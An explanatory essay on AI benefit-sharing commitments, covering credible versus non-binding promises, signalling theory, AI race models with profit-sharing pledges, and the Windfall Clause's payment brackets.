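# Telling binding commitments to share AI's benefits from statements of intent

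## What makes a promise to share AI's benefits believable

Benefit sharing means passing on gains from artificial intelligence, as money, shares or access, to people who do not own the company that developed it. Several leading developers have made it part of their stated purpose. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and that Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone". Both are statements of intent, in which an organisation publicly declares what it wants or plans to do but nobody can compel it to follow through. A binding commitment is a promise that an identified person or authority can enforce in law.

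Outsiders want to know whether a commitment is legally binding, and also whether the company will keep it once doing so becomes expensive. A commitment is credible if others have reason to expect the company to keep it even then. Economists and political scientists have studied credibility since the 1950s, mostly in relation to house buyers, job applicants and armies, and much of what they found also applies to AI companies.

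### What a developer can share

Dennis and colleagues identify three ways to share AI's benefits between countries. A developer can share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled staff and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems through applications, through interfaces that let other people's software use a model, or by releasing a model openly. Or it can share the financial proceeds as cash, as equity in the company or through a development fund.

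A promise of access is the hardest of these to judge. Selling access is the developer's business, and Dennis and colleagues note that the best-known chatbots already reach most countries. They also concede that markets may spread AI's benefits without special effort. A company that promises to make its product available to everyone may therefore be promising what it would have done for profit. Free computing power is a clearer sacrifice, since a chip that serves a charity cannot serve a paying customer at the same time. But sharing resources or access can also make dangerous capabilities available to more people.

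Money and shares are easier to count, and the owners give up whatever the recipient gains. Shares also rise in value with the company, so a gift of 5% of the company stays at 5% however large the company grows, unless it dilutes the holding by issuing new stock. Some shares carry votes, which give the recipient some control as well as wealth.

### From words to transfers

The table lists several forms a promise to share can take, in order of how hard it usually is for the promiser to back out.

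| Form | What it is | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | A mission statement, a list of principles, a remark in an interview | The organisation, whenever it likes |
| Personal pledge | A founder's or owner's promise to give away part of a fortune | The individual, unless a contract stands behind the pledge |
| Company policy | A rule that managers or directors adopt for the company | The people who adopted it, or their successors |
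| Contract | A promise to a named counterparty | The parties, if they agree to |
| Certificate of incorporation | The legal document that creates a company and fixes its purpose and share classes | Directors and shareholders, by whatever vote the law and the document require |
| Irrevocable transfer | Money or shares that already belong to someone else | Nobody on the giver's side |

The ranking reflects how binding a commitment is, regardless of its size, so a contract to donate a thousand dollars ranks above a billionaire's pledge to donate everything. Despite its name, the OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, not the company's certificate of incorporation. The best-known proposal for a contractual commitment is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI firm would agree in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments,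 asks companies to distinguish explanations of their plans from binding commitments. It adds that a firm unwilling to act alone can commit on condition that its rivals do the same.

Some legal terms describe more binding commitments. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company to name that benefit in its certificate of incorporation and its directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

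A charitable trust is property that trustees hold and must by law use for a charitable purpose. No private person owns the benefit, so a public official, in the United States a state attorney general, usually enforces the trust. A valid promise can go unenforced because the people it would help lack standing, which is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court.

A donor-advised fund is an account run by a charity. Donors cannot take back what they give to it, but they can recommend where the money goes. According to the IRS, the American tax authority, the charity has legal control and the donor keeps "advisory privileges". NCFP's *What are donor-advised funds?*, a guide for family philanthropists, compares the fund to a personal savings account for giving. The law treats the gift as complete on the day the money enters the account, even if none of it has yet gone to a working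 charity.

### Why talk is cheap and some gifts are not

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker can make it without giving anything up. A company that means to share its profits and one that means to keep them can publish the same promise, so the promise does not help anyone tell them apart. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that an AI developer's declaration of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent, because it is a signal only if companies that make such declarations reliably act on them. One test Rosenstock proposes is fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for.

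The standard account of what makes a signal hard to fake comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how productive applicants are, but they can see education. Education separates good applicants from bad only if it takes the good ones less money or effort. If it takes everyone the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and employers learn nothing. A costly signal, then, is an act that reveals sincerity because it burdens insincere parties more than sincere ones, enough to deter the insincere from copying it.

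Spence's numerical example can be adapted to AI firms. Suppose two firms look alike from outside, and each would gain $1 billion from being thought sincere rather than insincere, for example through easier recruitment and friendlier regulators. A firm can signal sincerity by making an irrevocable gift to charity. A gift of *y* costs the insincere firm *y*, but it costs the sincere firm only *y*/2, because that firm cares about the cause and values each dollar given at 50 cents.

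Suppose observers believe only firms that give at least $1.5 billion. The sincere firm gives because it gains $1 billion and loses $0.75 billion, a net gain of $0.25 billion. The insincere firm would gain $1 billion and lose $1.5 billion, so it doesn't give. The observers' belief is therefore correct and remains so in the next round. Any threshold between $1 billion and $2 billion works, because the insincere firm would give too if the threshold were lower, and even the sincere firm would refuse if it were higher.

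Now suppose the customary gift is $0.4 billion and half of all firms are insincere. If both kinds give, observers can only treat a giver as an average firm, which is worth half the full prize, or $0.5 billion. Giving still leaves an insincere firm $0.1 billion ahead and a sincere one $0.3 billion ahead, while a firm that gave nothing would be taken for insincere and get nothing. Every firm therefore gives, and observers can't tell which ones are sincere. In Spence's model this can happen whenever the gift, in billions of dollars, is smaller than 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share of insincere firms. A charity can still spend the $0.4 billion whatever the giver's motives were, whereas education in Spence's model adds nothing to output.

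Making a signal more expensive does not always make it more informative. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they find up-front costs poorly suited to this. An aggressive state gains more from lulling its rivals than a restrained one does, so it will match any sum the restrained state is ready to spend. In the example above, suppose passing for sincere is worth $3 billion to the insincere firm, perhaps because it alone has something to fear from regulators. It will now pay up to $3 billion while the sincere firm still stops at $2 billion, so no threshold separates them. Real AI firms may or may not resemble this case, but it is a reason not to infer sincerity from the size of a donation alone. Rosenstock raises the opposite problem, that a firm in a competitive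 market may not survive sending a signal expensive enough to be informative.

### Binding oneself

Signalling is about what a firm wants, whereas commitment changes what the firm will later find worth doing, so it can work even if the firm's aims are bad or may change. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" persuades no one. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the claim becomes true, and the seller can only take the offer or leave it. The bet works because the buyer cannot revoke it and the seller can see it.

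Schelling also noted that the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. A contract stops binding if the counterparty agrees to release whoever made the promise, so it helps to have many counterparties, or one whose reputation depends on never renegotiating.

Promises of benefit need a different arrangement from bargaining threats, because the recipient must be able to hold the promiser to the promise. Textbooks list being sued among the privileges of corporations. Schelling explains that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", and a corporation without that right would struggle to borrow money.

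The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished leaders who sink costs, by paying for something up front such as mobilising troops, from leaders who tie their hands, by ensuring they will suffer later if they fail to follow through. Scholars had often confused signalling with commitment, and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating them. For an AI company, a donation already made is a sunk cost. A contract with damages for breach ties its hands, and so does a public promise so specific that everyone would notice if the company broke it. A statement of intent is therefore not always cheap talk. "We will give 10% of this year's profit to these five charities by December" puts the company's reputation at stake, while a promise of broadly distributed benefits hardly does, since almost any conduct is compatible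 with it.

Many real acts combine an immediate cost with a change in later incentives. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising an army costs money at once and also improves the odds in a war, which changes what the state will later want to do. In the model, bluffing is possible when one act has both effects, but not when the two work separately. Transferring voting shares to an independent foundation also combines them, because the owners give up value now and the foundation then helps to decide what the company does.

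Later work added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. A sender incurs reducible costs at the start but recovers at least part of them by behaving as promised. In experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that all four kinds improved credibility when the cost was high, and that reducible costs did so even when it was low. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four kinds to AI developers and governments, with examples such as public commitments to test models and investment in more interpretable ones. In benefit sharing, the closest equivalent to a reducible cost would be a deposit that a firm forfeits if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest discuss this type of escrow for states and call it promising but largely untried.

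Patell and Guest raise two difficulties that are more serious for AI than for houses or armies. If AI brings enormous growth, a penalty that looks crushing today may look trivial by the time it is due. Intentions also drift, because new people take charge and power changes people. Both difficulties apply to companies, which replace chief executives and take on new investors. The first is a reason to promise percentages rather than fixed sums. The second is a reason to put the decision out of the company's reach early, while the people who want to give are still in charge. Companies have one advantage over states, because they remain subject to courts as long as the courts can make them obey, while a state with overwhelming power may have nobody left to punish it.

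### When legal force and credibility come apart

A firm may break a binding promise and keep a non-binding one, depending on what default would cost it. Suppose a firm owes $10 billion under a contract. Default would cost it $1 billion in reputation, plus $12 billion in damages and costs if somebody sues and wins. If a successful suit is certain, default costs $13 billion, so the firm pays. If the chance of one is 40%, default costs $5.8 billion on average (0.4 × 12 + 1), and a firm that looks only at the money will break its contract. Now suppose there is no contract and the firm has merely announced a gift of $0.5 billion. Going back on its word would still cost $1 billion in reputation, so it gives the money even though no court could make it.

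Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are binding but require little. Directors must balance profit against the public benefit, but they owe no duty to the people who would enjoy that benefit. Any informed and disinterested decision meets the balancing requirement unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A PBC could therefore comply without giving anything away. PBC status permits directors to share benefits, which matters if shareholders would otherwise object, but it does not set an amount they must share.

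There is also evidence of companies partly keeping promises that nobody could enforce. Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model, was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

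A zero may mean that a company did the work but did not disclose it, which is plausible for security measures. A high score may reflect things the company would have done anyway. None of the eight commitments obliged a company to hand over profits or shares, so the scores are better evidence about promises that cost little to keep than about expensive ones. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording and the lack of any way to check compliance, and both faults also occur in promises to share money.

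### Six questions for any promise

An observer can sort most promises by asking the following.

1. Who owes what to whom, and in which document? A strong answer names the company or person that owes, the recipient and the thing owed, in a signed contract or a filed certificate that outsiders can read. In a weak one, "we" will benefit "humanity", in a blog post. It also matters which company signed, since a subsidiary with no assets can promise anything.

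2. What triggers the duty, and how much is due? Strong terms rest on a figure that an auditor can check, with a formula for the amount. Weak ones leave the size or the moment to the giver's judgement. Schelling's example was the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid. In 1950 it announced larger allotments for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest, but it had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling thought some arbitrariness in the terms a fair price for making them observable.

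3. Who can enforce it? The best case is an outsider with standing, the money to litigate and a reason to do so. A promise that only the company's own directors or friendly shareholders can enforce is weak however solemn the document.

4. Who can change it, and by what vote? Strong protection requires the consent of someone who would lose by the change, or of an independent body. If the board can amend the promise by an ordinary vote, it is close to a policy. The law behind a promise can move as well. In 2019 the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) still demanded two-thirds of the voting stock before an ordinary company could become a PBC. The legislature lowered that bar in 2020, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, and the special two-thirds vote is gone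 from the current subchapter. A company that wants a higher bar has to write one into its own certificate.

5. Who controls the money? Trustees who are independent of the giver and owe a duty to the charitable purpose make a strong answer. A foundation whose board is also the company's board makes a weaker one, because the same people sit on both sides of any conflict. Donor-advised funds fall in between: the giver cannot take the money back but goes on recommending where it goes, and when.

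6. What has been delivered? The strong answer is a dated list of transfers with amounts and recipients, which the recipients confirm. Announcements, and pledges valued at a hoped-for share price, are weak. Delaware requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only every two years and only to its stockholders, unless its certificate asks for more. Partial delivery still counts as evidence. Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does, and who do not trust each other. Split into small alternating payments, the deal becomes safe for both, since neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each payment gives the other side a reason to expect the next.

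## Why binding promises to share are expected to make development safer

Some people expect binding promises to share profits to make AI development safer by reducing competitive pressure, although a company can make such a promise without committing to build its systems carefully. Testing a system takes time, as does holding it back until engineers understand it. A company that expects the winner to take nearly everything has a reason to skimp on both. If the winner must share the proceeds, a company loses less by coming second, so it has less to gain by skimping. A small mathematical model makes this argument precise and lets one calculate how much of the effect remains when rivals doubt the promise.

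### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and there is a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

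A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is enmity, or how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by undercutting the leader's safety by more than Δ. If the leader has chosen safety *s*, overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it chooses *s*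 = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity drops to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The leader runs the risk, but its size depends on how tempted the runner-up is to overtake.

More competitors make this race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. Under the same conditions, two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50% risk. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

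A little experimental evidence supports the part about the runner-up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which two players choose each round between safe development, which moves them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps and pays more immediately. The player who is ahead at the end receives a prize of 100 units, subject to the risk of a setback. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. However, the setback affects only a winner, so these players did not face the shared disaster that gives a runner-up in the model some reason to hold back.

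### Adding a pledge

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model with a binding promise that the winner will give a share τ of the prize to good causes. Donation enmity, *e*_wc, measures how bad a firm considers the donation compared with a disaster. At *e*_wc = 0.2, a firm values money given to the causes 80% as much as money it keeps.

Take a pledge of half the prize (τ = 0.5), with *e*_wc = 0.2 and firms that are otherwise bitter rivals (*e* = 1). A safe victory used to be worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Now the winner keeps half and values the donated half at 0.4, which makes 0.9. The loser also values the donation at 0.4. The gap between winning and losing has shrunk from the whole of the winner's payoff to 0.5/0.9, or 56% of it. That fraction is the effective enmity, *e*′, and the general formula is

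*e*′ = *e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ·*e*_wc).

The race then runs as before, with *e*′ in place of *e*.

The average risk for two firms with full information and μ = 1 depends on how often each size of lead occurs. Small leads are more common than large ones, and a lead of Δ has probability density 2(1 − Δ). Safety is Δ/*e*′ for leads below *e*′ and 1 for larger leads. Averaging over all leads gives an expected safety of 1 − *e*′ + *e*′²/3.

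Without a pledge, *e*′ is 1 and the risk of disaster is about 67%. Each firm wins half the time, a third of those wins avoid disaster, and losing is worth nothing, so each firm's expected payoff is 0.17. With the pledge, *e*′ is 0.56, the risk is about 45%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.36. Although the firms have pledged half the prize, their expected payoff roughly doubles, partly because disaster is less likely and partly because the loser also receives something.

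The cause matters as much as the sum, because a pledge makes the race safer only if the loser cares about where the money goes. If firms consider the donation worthless (*e*_wc = 1), the formula gives *e*′ = *e* for any pledge short of the whole prize, and the race is exactly as dangerous as before.

### What doubt does to the numbers

Bova and colleagues calculate these effects for pledges that the winner honours. The illustration here uses their formulas for pledges that the winner might break, a case not taken from their paper. Both firms' payoffs are linear in τ, so a firm that sees a 20% chance of the winner honouring a pledge of 0.5 will behave as if it were certain of a pledge of 0.1. This assumes that the chance is the same whichever firm wins and however safely it wins. The table applies this reasoning to the two-firm example.

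| Chance that the winner pays | Pledge in effect (τ) | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 58% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 51% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 45% | 0.36 |

A promise that rivals mostly disbelieve hardly changes the race. Raising its credibility from zero to 20% lowers the risk by three percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 100% lowers the risk by nearly six. The effect depends on whether the runner-up believes the leader. A leader who fully intends to share but can't show it gets no safety benefit, because the runner-up is still as tempted to overtake. Even a sincere statement of intent will therefore probably do little for safety.

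### Getting firms to sign, and to stay

A safer race benefits everyone in it, including firms that have made no pledge, so each firm might prefer to leave the pledging to others. Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, a device from the economics of public goods that binds nobody until everyone has signed. A firm would owe money only if it earned windfall profits and all its competitors had joined. Each firm therefore only has to decide whether it prefers a world in which everyone has signed to one in which nobody has. The drawback is that a single refusal leaves all the other firms unbound.

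Bova and colleagues find the highest donation enmity at which firms would still pledge to donate the entire prize. Such a pledge makes firms indifferent to who wins, and the winner then takes every precaution. The enmity limit is 1 minus the payoff a firm expects without a clause. In the two-firm example, it is 0.83, so the firms would sign unless they thought the donation at least 83% as bad as a disaster. In a milder race, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 2, the limit is about 0.4.

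The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because the firms then have less to lose by agreeing. The race is more dangerous when there are more firms, when there is more enmity between them, or when capability matters less. With enough competitors, firms would sign even if they would rather a rival won than have the money go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make the race more dangerous to get firms to negotiate, since the negotiations might still fail.

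Firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead may regret it later. Bova and colleagues therefore compare an early clause with a late one, which firms negotiate once they know each other's capabilities. They find that firms often prefer the late clause. For example, without a clause, a leader with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.4 has a safety level and a payoff of 0.4. If all firms sign a pledge to share about 65% of the prize, again with *e*_wc = 0.2, the leader can take every precaution without fear of being overtaken. Its payoff rises to 0.87, and the runner-up's rises from 0 to 0.52. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to drop an early clause mid-race, although a leader would like to negotiate a smaller pledge.

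How often a leader would rather have no clause depends on how bitter the rivalry is. A leader that is far enough ahead would be safe anyway, so it gets nothing in return for the money it pledges. Under the half-prize pledge, the same formulas imply that a leader would rather have no clause if its safety without one would exceed 90%. That happens in 1% of races when *e* is 1 and in about 30% when *e* is 0.5. These races least need a clause for safety, but without one the intended recipients would still lose their money.

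The argument has a larger gap after the race ends. Once the winner's AI has worked, the pledge has already had its effect on safety, and the winner does better by keeping everything, which is worth 1, than by paying what it pledged, which leaves it with 0.9. Nothing in the race itself gives it a reason to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge, citing the original Windfall Clause proposal, that a firm with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The safety benefit during the race therefore depends on rivals expecting the law, or something else, to make the winner pay when it is strongest.

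### Promising safety directly

Firms could also promise to develop AI safely, without sharing the prize. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study such promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. Two developers race over many rounds. Safe development is slower and costs more, but a winner that developed unsafely may lose everything.

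If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the risk of losing everything. Below 33%, the racers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above about 78%, they learn to be safe without any help. In between, they would all do better to be safe but learn to be unsafe. Punishing every unsafe developer helps in that middle range, but it can also suppress risk-taking that benefits the group when the risk is low.

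Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of racers agree beforehand to act safely. Only a racer that agrees and then breaks its word is punished. Either the other racer or an outside institution slows it down. When the risk is low, most racers decline the agreement and take risks openly. In much of the middle range of risk, the most successful racers agree, keep their word, punish those who don't, and act unsafely towards anyone who won't agree. If punishment sets the punisher back too much relative to the harm it does, some racers agree and then cheat.

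Bova and colleagues' clause requires every firm to take part, whereas these agreements work between pairs of firms and remain useful when some refuse. Han and colleagues add that the Windfall Clause would need substantial new legal machinery, while ordinary contracts could enforce promises of safety. Someone must still detect a breach, however, and an auditor can check a year's profits and a bank transfer more easily than whether a laboratory cut its testing short. A pledge of money may therefore be easier to enforce, even if it affects safety less directly.

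### Signals, trust and norms

Other arguments for the link do not depend on the race model. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Windfall Clause*, the full version of the proposal, that signing is a convincing, costly signal that a firm intends to develop AI ethically. If so, signatures could help staff, investors and officials identify leaders who want more than wealth, and such leaders might end up in charge of frontier AI development.

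By Spence's reasoning, a signature is weak evidence of sincerity, because signing costs a firm little whether or not it is sincere. O'Keefe and colleagues count this as one of the clause's attractions: windfall profits are so unlikely that a firm gives up little in expectation. Outsiders could learn more from the signature of a firm that expected to make trillions, since that firm would believe it was giving up a lot. A transfer of shares today would be an even clearer signal.

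O'Keefe and colleagues also expect a clause to win over employees, who may prefer to work for a socially responsible firm, and governments, which may be slower to tax or seize a company that has already promised the public a share. A foreign government would have to consider how other countries would react if it nationalised a firm that had promised to share its profits worldwide. In an earlier, shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) add that sharing across borders could make countries compete less fiercely for AI's benefits. This would be the same mechanism as in the race model, but between states instead of firms.

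Goodwill does not always make a firm more cautious, though, because a firm that recruits more easily can use the extra talent to go faster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the added speed makes the race safer if the firm is already ahead, because its lead grows, but more dangerous if it is just behind, because the gap closes.

The link through norms is the least definite. Many companies have published ethical principles, and critics have called some of them "ethics washing". O'Keefe and colleagues hope that a binding clause would give the industry a concrete example to follow and strengthen an emerging norm of developing AI for the common good. But firms could adopt a norm of sharing profits without changing how they test their models, so the effect on safety would depend on companies treating profit-sharing and safety testing as part of the same responsibility.

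### Objections to the race model

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only one team wins. Real markets often have room for several firms, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the advantage of being first in AI may be weak or absent. If so, firms have less reason to cut corners, and there is less corner-cutting for a pledge to prevent. Bova and colleagues say their model still needs to be extended to allow multiple winners.

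A newer model, in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, relaxes this assumption. Three labs compete for a prize, but each also has a business that it keeps whoever wins. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize, and a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55% of the time. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe when the prize is half of the industry's total value. If the prize is only a quarter, the labs slow down and the probability falls to 48.7%. Gan does not model pledges, but a promise that shrank the prize and left the rest of each business alone should also slow the labs and lower the risk. This should hold even if the labs didn't care about the recipients, because each would still have a business to protect from catastrophe.

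In Gan's model, a smaller prize cannot fully solve the problem, because each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates and so goes too fast even with nothing to win. Removing the contest for the prize entirely leaves a 12% probability of catastrophe, compared with 6% under a common rule on how much computing power labs put into research. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of dividing up that gap. Gan chose these inputs as a scenario rather than estimating them from data, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

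Firms might also hold back without promising anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable one gets ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses out of self-interest until safety catches up. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A believable pledge seems most useful in that middle range, where it might lead the firms to expect restraint from each other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made the race safer, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot react to each other.

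In all these models except Han and colleagues', a disaster would ruin every firm. Bova and colleagues note that a disaster short of extinction fits their model if it hits all firms equally, for example because governments respond by banning the technology. Many plausible accidents would not affect all firms equally. If an accident mainly hurts bystanders, or leads to a fine for the firm that caused it and leaves its rivals unharmed, firms lack the shared fear that makes them willing to give up profit for safety. Liability law or regulation would then affect their conduct more directly than a pledge to share profits.

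Bova and colleagues' results also depend on every firm signing. They do not calculate what happens when only one of the two bitter rivals pledges half the prize, but their payoffs can be reworked to do so. When the signatory is ahead, its rival has less reason to overtake, and the race is safer. When the other firm is ahead, the pledge changes nothing, because the signatory still loses everything by coming second. The average risk is about 57%, compared with 67% if neither signs and 45% if both do. Both firms gain from the pledge, but the rival gains more, with an expected payoff of 0.27 compared with the signatory's 0.23.

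A lone pledge does some good, provided that the firm making it keeps its lead. O'Keefe and colleagues list competitiveness among the properties a clause should have, since a firm that owes part of its future profits could lose ground to one that doesn't. Investors might prefer the firm without the obligation. Gan finds a similar weakness in promises to go slowly. When one of the three labs alone cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the rule bound all three.

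The last objection is that a promise to donate profits shares only part of what firms are racing for. The winner keeps its technology, its influence over governments and its say in what happens next. Bova and colleagues treat the prize as divisible, and say it could stand for economic power as well as profit. But suppose half of the appeal of winning is power that the pledge doesn't share. A pledge of half the profits then shares only a quarter of the prize, and the risk in the two-firm example is 58% instead of 45%, the same as if rivals thought the pledge had a 50% chance of being kept.

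Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, goes further and argues that a clause could increase the winner's power. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company has a personal claim on 10% of its profits. If half of the profits must go to charity and the executive chooses the charities, that claim drops to 5%, but the executive now directs another 50%. An executive with strong political views may prefer this arrangement, and it makes losing worse for a rival with opposite views. The rival also loses any share of the profits that would have come through ordinary investments.

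In Bova and colleagues' terms, the winner here likes the donation and the loser does not. Their model uses a single value of *e*_wc for both, so it cannot represent this case. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest distributing the money through bodies that the firm would not run. This would answer much of the objection, but Larks replies that management would still have wide discretion in setting up such a body. Larks proposes that firms name the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. If the money goes to the same people whoever wins, that part of the prize gives nobody a reason to race.

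## The Windfall Clause: a contract to give away extreme profits

The fullest design for a binding commitment to share AI's profits comes from O'Keefe and colleagues, who published it in 2020 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. OpenAI was among the funders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested the idea in 2014, but O'Keefe and his co-authors worked out who would sign, what would trigger a payment, how much a firm would owe and whether American law would let it promise that much. Their figures were illustrative, and they were not confident that firms should adopt the clause.

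The contract is between the AI firm, called the signatory, and the distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it for the public good. The distributor has standing to sue because the firm made the promise to it.

The parties to a contract can agree to cancel it, so the choice of distributor matters a great deal. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possibilities. One is a fund whose expert managers, living in different countries, make grants to the most cost-effective projects. Its charter could appoint an outside "contract plaintiff" with the right to monitor and sue the managers. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The last is a group of specialist teams that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

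Governments might want to tax the same profits. The proposal tentatively allows a well-designed global tax to replace the firm's obligation, and suggests that an independent body could decide whether a tax qualifies.

### The formula

The amount a firm owes depends on its annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall. Their brackets work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar figures in the table assume a gross world product of $117 trillion, roughly its level in 2025.

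| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this bracket | Bracket in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $117 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $11.7 trillion |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 2%. The total would be 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of the firm's profit.

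The other worked example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, a year in which gross world product is forecast to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.41 trillion and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion. The total of about $488 billion is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

Because the lower brackets always apply, no firm would give away half its profit. Even a firm whose profit equaled 10% of gross world product would owe only 18% of that profit. These brackets would therefore do less to calm a race than the half-prize pledge in the earlier example.

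O'Keefe and colleagues chose the brackets to satisfy six requirements, or desiderata:

- **Transparency.** Outsiders should be able to check easily what a firm owes. Courts are also readier to enforce definite terms.
- **Scale-sensitivity.** The threshold should rise with the world economy, since a profit that looks extraordinary today may look modest after decades of fast growth.
- **Adequacy.** The sums should be large enough to make a difference to the unemployment and inequality that AI might cause.
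- **Pre-windfall commitment.** A firm should owe small amounts before it owes large ones.
- **Incentive alignment.** Earning more should always leave the firm with more. The rate jumps from 1% to 20% at the windfall threshold, but the total owed rises without a jump.
- **Competitiveness.** Signing should not cause a firm to lose to rivals that haven't signed.

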